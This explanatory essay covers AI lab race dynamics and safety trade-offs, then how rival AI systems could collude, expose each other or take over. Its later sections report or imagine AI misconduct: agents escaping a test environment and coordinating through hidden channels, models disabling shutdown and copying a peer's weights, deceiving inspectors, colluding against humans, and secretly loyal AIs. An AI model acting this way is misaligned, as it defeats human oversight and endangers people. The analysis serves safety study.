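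OpenBrain could show its rivals the evidence and ask them to stop too. But in AI 2027, DeepCent already knows about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem. It continues because slowing down would put it further behind, and it settles for an alignment method that its experts hope won't slow it down much. An American company might reason the same way. With several American rivals, OpenBrain would have to persuade all of them to stop, or persuade the government to stop them.

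A leader can also use up its lead gradually by moving some of its research compute to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. On that assumption, a leader that moved a fifth of its research compute to safety would slow down by about 11%. A one-month lead would then last nine months, the length of AI 2027's whole takeoff, or seven months if everyone's compute kept doubling every six months. If half of the company's compute had been going to research, safety would gain 10% of the total, compared with the 3% that OpenBrain gives to alignment. So a one-month lead is enough for a lot of routine safety work, but not for scrapping the best model and starting again.

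### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

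A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 1, losing to a team that wins safely is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives the leader's highest sustainable level of safety:

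*s* = Δ / *e* (but never more than 1)

With total enmity, the leader can use its whole lead for safety work, but no more, as OpenBrain tries to do. With an enmity of 0.5, it can do twice as much, because the second team would rather see a careful rival win than win carelessly itself. If the top two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

Extra teams make a narrow gap at the top more likely. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), again capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when enmity is total. A *μ* of 1 means taking risks can matter as much as skill, while a *μ* of 4 makes skill much more important.

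| Teams | *μ* = 1, skills unknown | *μ* = 1, skills known | *μ* = 4, skills unknown | *μ* = 4, skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 0% | 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress, a result its abstract calls surprising. A team that doesn't know where it stands expects the race to depend mostly on skill, so it gives up only some safety. When two teams know they are close, each can win by cutting safety slightly more than the other, so they keep cutting until almost none is left. Real companies can see each other's released models and often guess at the internal ones, so they are closer to the second case.

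The model leaves out a lot. The race has one winner, skill never changes, nobody copies anybody, and teams choose once without being able to react. Precautions never help to sell a product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster also leaves every team with nothing, so no team can hope to survive a rival's mistake. (A windfall clause is a promise to share enormous profits. In this model it would work by lowering enmity.)

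### When safety takes time

In Gan's model, companies become safer mainly by waiting, because safety knowledge builds up month by month. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate software engineering and one that beats top experts at everything. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

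Gan takes two starting figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The question for each laboratory is how much danger a month's delay must remove to be worth accepting. Gan's answer for a racing laboratory is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is how much value a month's delay costs (0.25%), *κ* is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner (half).

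For three laboratories, this comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and competition for the market accounts for 7.5. The other 0.5 arises because each laboratory considers only the third of the danger it creates for the industry that falls on itself. Only the 0.25 points would count against a rule binding all three, since it would delay them equally and leave their chances of winning the market unchanged.

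The contest doesn't need to be winner-take-all. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory with a one-year head start over two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. A one-month head start improves its odds against each rival by only 8%.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
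| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three, under a common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Extra laboratories strengthen the motive to race because each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the total danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that an extra laboratory does not change the industry's total danger at any given speed. If each extra laboratory instead adds its own full danger, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

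Spillovers remove the motive to race only if they are complete and immediate. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, because that research would also advance every other laboratory. They would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. In practice, findings spread more slowly. Rivals have usually matched a record-setting released model in two to three months, and in Gan's calibration a two-month head start still improves the odds by about 16%. Companies also keep some methods private, and published findings reach foreign competitors.

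A cut by one laboratory achieves much less than a cut that binds all three. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a binding cut. When Gan gives safety 25% of every laboratory's compute, the laboratories respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. For this reason Gan expects the White House accord, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

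These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three laboratories choose to spend half their compute on research, so the model can't be used to estimate how hard they really race. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less of the danger, though a common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%. The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, and AI 2027's lasts nine. If the strength of the contest stays the same, the laboratories race even faster in a short takeoff.

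### Where the models part

In both models, more competitors create more danger because finishing first is valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can use its advantage to be more cautious, which supports AI 2027's idea that a long lead improves safety. But in Gan's model, the laboratories are identical and choose one pace for the whole takeoff, so none has a lead to use this way.

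The two models also seem to disagree about openness, because they deal with different kinds of it. In one, it is dangerous for companies to know that a rival is close, while the solution in the other is full publication, which gives companies everything their rivals have. Companies can learn from benchmark scores that a rival is close, but they get very little of what the rival has.

Neither model lets a company slow down and then speed up again if its rival cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does, with two firms that can change speed at any moment. Disaster becomes possible once their technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the firms are level, both pause when they are only slightly past that point, but race when they are far past it. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pausing. A tie therefore need not be a disaster if it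 comes early enough. Gan cites a finding by the economists Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make this kind of restraint harder to sustain. A company that can see its rival speeding up can respond in time, so it risks less by waiting. Information has the opposite effect in the 2013 model.

### Reasons not to hurry

The argument against a race to the bottom is that coming first may be worth little. If rivals catch up in two months and customers then switch, the leader gains only two months of extra sales. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest reduces the share of compute used for research from 50% to 8% and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The top place on Epoch AI's index changed companies six times in under two years, which suggests that the value of being first has not lasted long. But executives who accept AI 2027's theory of takeoff, and so believe that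 automated research will turn a one-month lead into a permanent advantage, will expect a far larger prize and have a reason to race.

In *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very little safety, because all of them would prefer another outcome. Suppose two companies race so carelessly that disaster is 80% likely, leaving each with a 10% chance of winning safely. If they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the winner could be more careful. If that cut the risk of disaster to 10%, each company would have a 45% chance of winning safely before the toss. Ord also suggests agreements that cover only part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

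This shows that a better bargain exists, but it works only if the loser of the toss keeps it. OpenAI has made a roughly similar promise. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. In a close race, OpenAI could easily dispute that the other project was ahead, and it would also judge that project's values.

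Companies can also compete on reliability, as Elaris does in Veld's scenario. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this with companies that share a market in proportion to their speed. Careless companies risk being found out and earning nothing that round. If carelessness doubles a company's speed, one careless company facing one careful rival gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. A 25% chance of being found out cancels the gain. With four careful rivals, it takes a 40% chance. The model also includes a prize for winning the whole race, which increases the incentive to be careless.

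Competition on reliability protects people best against faults that customers can see. Buyers may leave if an assistant deletes their files. But in AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 does excellent work while deceiving its makers, so a market that rewards good work would reward Agent-4.

Whether a company is careful also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a careful player earns 59 points against another careful player and 5.4 against a careless one. Unless disaster strikes, a careless player earns 121.6 against a careful one and 68 against another careless one. Among players who never change their approach, carelessness is the only stable outcome if the risk of disaster is below about 52%, and care is the only one above 92%. In between, each player does best by doing what the other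 does. The paper's finding that falling behind drives unsafe development also complicates the 2013 model, which attributes the danger to being level. A race that stayed close would leave fewer companies desperate to catch up.

### What the companies have done

The clearest evidence that competition shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

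That month OpenAI also revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't add much to the overall risk.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 when, according to Time, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. One of its leaders said that such commitments made little sense for one company while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to what the 2013 model predicts. In a tight race, the leading company may not be sure that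 it is ahead, and the companies behind it have not promised to delay.

Companies have sometimes matched each other's precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Less than two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions on biological risks with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, or the two companies' models may have reached the same threshold at about the same time.

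Anthropic also kept models like Claude Mythos Preview from the public for two months in spring 2026, even though OpenAI was soon selling a rival. Anthropic lost sales but could still use Mythos for its own research, so it gave up much less than OpenBrain did by shutting down Agent-4. The delay is evidence that a company in a close race will hold back a product, which is easier than holding back its research.

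In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for pacing in September. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI.

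These statements fit Gan's model, in which each laboratory would gain from a common rule and lose by slowing down alone. They are also easy to make. Overall, competition seems to have weakened promises and shortened some tests, but the evidence comes from a few cases at two companies, and nobody has shown that a shorter test missed a fault that a longer one would have caught.

### What competitors may agree on

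Companies that want a common rule could try to write one themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists what they might do together, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing safety methods and compute, and pausing development if a model crosses an agreed threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an information-sharing agreement that March, but they have published few details of it.

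American antitrust law makes companies cautious about cooperating further on safety. Felstead examines the danger that a court would see a safety agreement as a way to restrict output, fix prices, divide up the market or share sensitive commercial information. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law allows. Even a company that would probably win in court may decide that safety cooperation isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit.

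The kinds of cooperation that the models predict would help most also carry the greatest legal risk. Joint testing hardly affects the race. An agreement to slow down comes much closer to restricting output, and complete publication, which ends the race in Gan's model, would require a company to give competitors its most valuable information.

Antitrust law leaves some room for companies to cooperate on safety. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards against the harm to competition, instead of condemning them outright. Gan would treat safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing rules for shared research.

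An antitrust exemption wouldn't make companies keep an agreement. A company that secretly exceeded any shared limit would improve its chances of winning the race, so the others would need a way to check for violations. A government order would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies could obey it without making a deal with each other. It could also provide for inspectors.

### Pacing several companies at once

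The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes what such an order might contain. Where AI 2027 gives OpenBrain the rivals' chips, this proposal leaves the companies separate and limits all of them. It has four options:

- A temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That would leave 5% for making AI more capable.
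- A ban on using new models for AI research, perhaps until nine months after they finish training.
- A limit on the risk each company may create, with independent assessors to estimate it.

Publishing the safety research is meant to stop companies from passing off other work as safety. A company that used the safety compute to improve its models would fund all of that work but share the benefit with its competitors. This is Gan's argument for open publication, applied to a quarter of the compute.

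The nine-month rule would make small leads less likely to grow into large ones, because a leader would gain little from having the newest model in-house. In October of AI 2027, it would have limited OpenBrain to doing research with models no newer than January's Agent-2, which has a multiplier of 3, compared with 50 for Agent-4.

The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on risk, if the government has time to prepare it and competent people to run it. Fixing shares of compute would add time mostly early in takeoff, when AIs are weaker. A month gained later is worth more, because better AIs can help with safety research. A risk limit would also reward a company for switching to a slower but safer design. But a risk limit depends on judgement, so a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked, whereas a rule about compute shares treats all companies alike.

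In the AI Futures Project's example, this regime cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, with three companies each running a risk of roughly 1% a month. Over 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42%. With five companies it would be about 60%, so the limit for each company would have to get stricter as the number of companies grew.

American rules can give safety work only limited time, because China could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Gan's common rule cuts the risk only to 47% if the delay is limited to 12 months, compared with 6% if there is no limit. China may be in less of a hurry than this assumes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China doesn't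 yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

The companies could also agree on risk limits voluntarily. The AI Futures Project says this would resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each company could ease off a little as the others did, but any one of them could restart the race.

### Plan A

The United States would need China's agreement to get more than a year for safety work. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario with such a deal, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

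Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to datacentres that both can inspect, and control where new chips go. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but only up to a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend years on alignment.

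A shared ceiling would make the race closer by design. The leader would have to wait at the ceiling while followers catch up, so it would lose nothing by spending that time on safety work. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to finish its safety work before its lead runs out. Under Plan A, the time available would instead depend on how long the deal lasts.

The plan also recommends that companies publish all their AI research, which would make cheating harder to hide and reduce the reward for private discoveries. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with publishing an edited version, keeping algorithms secret, and banning large-scale AI research. Of these options, full publication does the most to inform public debate about safety, but it leaves algorithmic secrets unprotected. Companies that have spent billions on those secrets would presumably oppose it.

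According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, and governments have to decide whether to allow it. The critic expects governments to want rules for such cases, since the plan's ultimate threat is that they destroy each other's compute.

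A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that there would still be several private companies to regulate. The reader argued that if politicians believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, they would take the companies over, and if they didn't, they would have no reason to make a deal with China.

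## What several rival AI systems would mean for takeover and human control

In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain's Agent-5 is advising much of the American government by early 2028 while secretly gathering power to take over. DeepCent-2, its Chinese rival, would do the same if it had the chance, so it recognises the plot early enough to warn people. But DeepCent-2 is misaligned too, and the two AIs instead agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

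A closer race among American companies would produce more AIs of comparable strength. They could protect people only if at least one of them would side with people over the other AIs and was strong enough to affect the outcome.

### The odds that one AI is aligned

In a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that several superintelligences would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeated all the others, it would have a 10% chance of sharing those values. If a large population of AIs survived, about a tenth of them would share those values, and people would have powerful advocates.

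That argument relies on there being many AIs, but a close race might produce only three or four leading ones. A company may run hundreds of thousands of copies of its model, but the copies have the same training and probably the same goals. The table shows the odds for three AIs if each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | At least one of three is aligned | All three are aligned |
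|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |

Three AIs are safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect people from the rest, but more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can do irreparable harm, for instance with an engineered disease. Extra AIs look most attractive when alignment is unlikely. In the 10% row, going from one AI to three raises the chance that at least one is aligned by 17 percentage points. In the 90% row, it raises that chance by only 10 points and lowers the chance that all are aligned by 17.

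Racing may also make each AI less likely to be aligned. In an exchange under *genericmodel's Shortform*, a forum participant used *p* for the chance that a racing company's AI is misaligned and *q* for the chance that a careful monopolist's AI is. With two racing companies, the chance that both AIs are misaligned would be *p*², so the monopolist is the safer choice only if *q* is below *p*². If *p* is 90%, for example, *q* has to be below 81%. The participant thought that AI 2027 puts *p* close to 1 and *q* close to zero, in which case a second racing company hardly helps.

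An aligned AI also has to survive its rivals. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AI to become powerful attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends itself as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff. With a lag of 30 days and a defence that takes 10 days to prepare, the second AI survives only if the attack takes more than 40 days. The length of takeoff drops out, because both AIs go through it. In one example, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find at least a 92% chance that only one AI remains.

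By this model, a one-month lead could be enough to eliminate every rival. But Agent-5 has reasons to go slowly, because people still have nuclear weapons and could shut it down. It prefers to work through existing institutions, and the killing doesn't start until mid-2030, more than two years after Agent-5 appears. DeepCent is only three months behind, so its AI has plenty of time to become a threat. The model also assumes that AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining, but in AI 2027 they do.

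### Similar methods, similar flaws

The weakest part of the table is its assumption of independence. The companies hire each other's researchers, copy each other's methods and train on much of the same text. If a common training method teaches AIs to look honest instead of being honest, it will probably do so at every company that uses it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that combining several safety techniques gives no more protection than using one if they all fail under the same conditions.

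Suppose each of the three AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned. Suppose also that half the time they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and half the time each one's alignment is independent of the others'. Compared with full independence, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 27% to 19%, and the chance that all three are aligned rises from 0.1% to 5%. Shared methods therefore reduce both the chance that at least one AI is aligned and the chance that at least one is misaligned.

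Incidents in 2026 suggest that different companies' AIs can develop the same fault. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems shared methods of attack on a hidden message board they had built out of file names. At least one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so, and there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. The UK AI Security Institute also found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories across separate test runs.

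OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under another agent's direction. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The evidence is fairly weak, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson recommends that companies use different models to monitor their AIs, ideally models from a different family. A company far ahead of its rivals would have no equally capable outside model to use.

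Differences between AIs can help people even if none of the AIs is fully aligned. Collina, Goel and colleagues study a user who deals with several AIs, each misaligned in its own way, in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). If some weighted average of the AIs' preferences comes close to the user's, competition between them can serve the user well. Such an average might exist if, for example, one AI cares too much about speed and another too much about caution. But no average removes a bias that all the AIs share, such as a desire to avoid shutdown.

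### Whether rivals would expose each other

Each AI has a reason to reveal a rival's takeover plot, since it would lose out if the plot succeeded. Companies also have a commercial reason to find faults in each other's models. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, argues that a single organisation would put less effort into testing its AI for deception than a whole industry would.

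But a misaligned AI takes a risk when it exposes another. If DeepCent-2 told people how Agent-5 had deceived them, they would know what to look for in DeepCent-2, and might shut down both. An aligned AI has no such deception to hide, so Elara-3 can help test Agent-4 in Veld's scenario. People can therefore count on one AI to expose another mainly when the first is already trustworthy.

Experiments give another reason for doubt. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models from American and Chinese companies. In one test, a model graded work that deserved to fail, knowing that a failing grade would shut down the AI that had produced it. Across the tests, models inflated grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied the other AI's weights to a safe server, at rates of up to 99%, though nobody had asked them to protect it. They did this most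 for AIs that had cooperated with them before, but also for uncooperative ones. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models planned how to help in notes they believed nobody would monitor.

This may be reluctance to harm a colleague rather than loyalty among AIs. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and the four models in that test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. An AI that protects its colleagues is still a poor auditor, but it might be stricter with a competitor's AI that it had never worked with.

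AIs with conflicting goals can turn on each other quickly. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, several Claude agents shared a codebase, and each was told to convert it to a different programming language. They tried to shut each other down and escalated to self-replicating malware. So AIs from the same company don't always collude, and rivals wouldn't necessarily protect each other. But an AI that is willing to sabotage a rival won't necessarily tell people the truth about it.

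People could also try to influence which AI prevails by siding with one of them. Early in takeoff, people still control the chips, electricity and weapons that the AIs need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining a coalition. An AI that expected to lose to a stronger rival might accept a limited but secure role under human protection, unless the rival offered it something better.

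### What two AIs could gain from a deal

In Gatlen's example of such an offer, open conflict would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of taking control and DeepCent's AI a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that they destroy each other. Instead of fighting, they could hold a lottery and delete the loser.

| Outcome | Open conflict | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
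| Both destroyed | 50% | 0% |

If each AI cares only about its own chance of control, Gatlen's 80/20 lottery doubles both chances, from 40% to 80% for Agent-5 and from 10% to 20% for its rival. The gain comes from the 50% that fighting would have wasted. Any lottery that gives Agent-5 between 40% and 90% leaves neither AI worse off than fighting. Gatlen's split keeps the four-to-one ratio of their strength, while an even split of the gain would give Agent-5 65% and its rival 35%. The two AIs could therefore both want a deal and still fail to agree on its terms.

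The 50% chance that the AIs destroy each other may be the best part of the original odds for people, who might regain control if they survived the fighting. The lottery removes that chance, so the AIs' entire gain could come at human expense.

In one small example of AIs cooperating at others' expense, Claude began to form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training and some training specific to business. This suggests that companies can do something about such behaviour, at least once they notice it.

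### Why the deal might fail

DeepCent's AI, the weaker of the two, may not be able to tell whether Agent-5 is rigging the lottery. If Agent-5 is, DeepCent's AI gets nothing. A 20% share is therefore better than a 10% chance from fighting only if DeepCent's AI puts the chance of cheating below 50%. It could demand a larger share to make up for the risk, but Agent-5 won't accept less than the 40% it could get by fighting. Even with the other 60%, DeepCent's AI should refuse if it thinks cheating is more than 83% likely.

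An honest lottery also leaves the loser with a reason to break the deal. If Agent-5 loses the draw, keeping its promise means deletion, while fighting might still give it a 40% chance of winning. Each AI could give the other the means to delete it, but the other might use them before the draw. Gatlen points out that no third party is powerful enough to enforce the result.

In AI 2027, people unknowingly enforce a deal between the American and Chinese AIs. The AIs propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the two governments believe will serve both countries. Each country then replaces the old AI on its chips with Consensus-1 under international monitoring, so neither AI has to trust the other to delete itself.

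Gatlen doubts that two AIs could combine their values so easily, and guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year just to extract its own values and transplant them accurately. But AI 2027 gives the AIs about that long, since they reach an agreement in 2028 and the public deal follows in 2029. Agent-4 has also rewritten much of Agent-5 as readable code, which should make Agent-5 easier to inspect than today's AIs. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AIs able to read each other's code could help people make lasting agreements, but the same ability would also help AIs make agreements against people.

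A secret deal among AIs should get harder as their number grows, because any one of them could reveal it. If each AI independently had an 80% chance of joining, two would both join 64% of the time, and four would all join 41% of the time. But AIs with similar training would be more likely to make the same choice.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story in which companies adopt software to automate their management, and companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than banks and regulators can follow, and people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up things that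 people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with software that replaces engineers before managers, and with banks that automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. Shutting down one company's AI wouldn't stop it, because a competitor would take over that company's role. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the AIs.

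However, the companies' AIs in this story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned AI could automate a company just as fully and still use the proceeds for its owners, who need air and water. The danger returns if alignment makes an AI less productive, since careless companies would then outcompete careful ones. It also returns if each AI serves its own owners and none protects what everyone shares. Anthropic has found that an organisation of individually aligned agents tends to make trade-offs that a single agent wouldn't. The difference was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent.

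Critch's slower versions unfold over years, so they fit a long period with many competing AIs better than they fit AI 2027's nine-month takeoff. But in AI 2027, a single pair of rivals is enough to create pressure to take humans out of the loop. Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and the generals put aside their discomfort about giving up human control. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

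Critch also imagines two countries with automated systems that retaliate against any apparent attack, where one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of conflict between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. Their preference for several AIs depends on lasting conflict being rare, but they don't estimate how likely such conflict is.

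### Executives and governments

An AI that reliably obeys people could still help a few of them take power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), another AI Futures Project scenario, supposes that companies can give AIs the goals they want but can't easily check what goals an AI has. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead, because a single group would find it harder to act against government and society if several companies were close competitors. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2–20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AIs don't take over first. They think the chance is higher if takeovers by small groups are included.

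In Kastner's story, OpenBrain's chief executive has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request. In August 2027 he claims to be investigating spies and gets a few submissive employees to give him the access he needs to switch off monitoring. Copies of Agent-3 then train OpenBrain's AIs to be secretly loyal to him. Agent-4 passes the loyalty on to Agent-5, and nobody else notices.

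In AI 2027, rival companies are still an obstacle in early 2028, when they are three to six months behind. Their AIs compete for influence and limit what Agent-5 can do without being found out. The leading company's chief executive therefore gets the President to merge the American projects. The rivals' leaders insist that their own AIs inspect Agent-5 first, but Agent-5 is so much more capable than those AIs that it passes their tests by deception. The government then attributes the leaders' remaining suspicions to envy.

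The inspection comes too late to be a fair test of whether rivals can protect each other. If a comparable AI had examined OpenBrain's models in August, while the chief executive was still tampering with them, it would have had a much better chance of detecting it. Even a company one month behind could be outmatched if it waited until late in takeoff to inspect. Regular inspections from the start would make better use of a close race than a single audit before a merger.

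More companies also mean more chief executives who might try this. If each had a 10% chance of trying, three companies would produce about three times as many attempts as one, so they would be safer only if each attempt were less than a third as likely to succeed. That seems plausible while the companies have similarly capable AIs, because a plotter would have to deceive or defeat the others. It becomes less plausible if the others can be persuaded to join in.

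Competition among AI companies does less to restrain a government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon turned to other companies' models. A President who wanted AI for an illegal purpose would need only one willing company. A single dominant company could refuse more effectively, but a President who took control of it would control all the most powerful AIs.

AI 2027's slowdown ending tries to divide power inside a single project. Each member of the project's committee can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AIs, so none can secretly get superhuman help against the rest. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to OpenBrain's AI, partly because members might otherwise speak out publicly. Some members ran competing companies before the merger, which gives them reason to watch each other. But if the members ever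 agreed among themselves, nobody outside would have a comparable AI to resist them with. Kastner calls the concentration of power in this committee a less than desirable part of the ending.

Several companies are harder for one person to control, but they also give more people access to dangerous AI. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview will spread to competitors and eventually to open models. A smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment without overwhelming force.

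Kastner proposes monitoring that no employee of an AI company, including the chief executive, can tamper with, and rules that cover the AIs a company uses internally as well as those it sells. A government would have only one company to inspect if there were a single leader, but missing a plot there could be enough to lose control. If there were several leading companies, the government would have to inspect them all, but each company's rivals could help the government find what its inspections missed.
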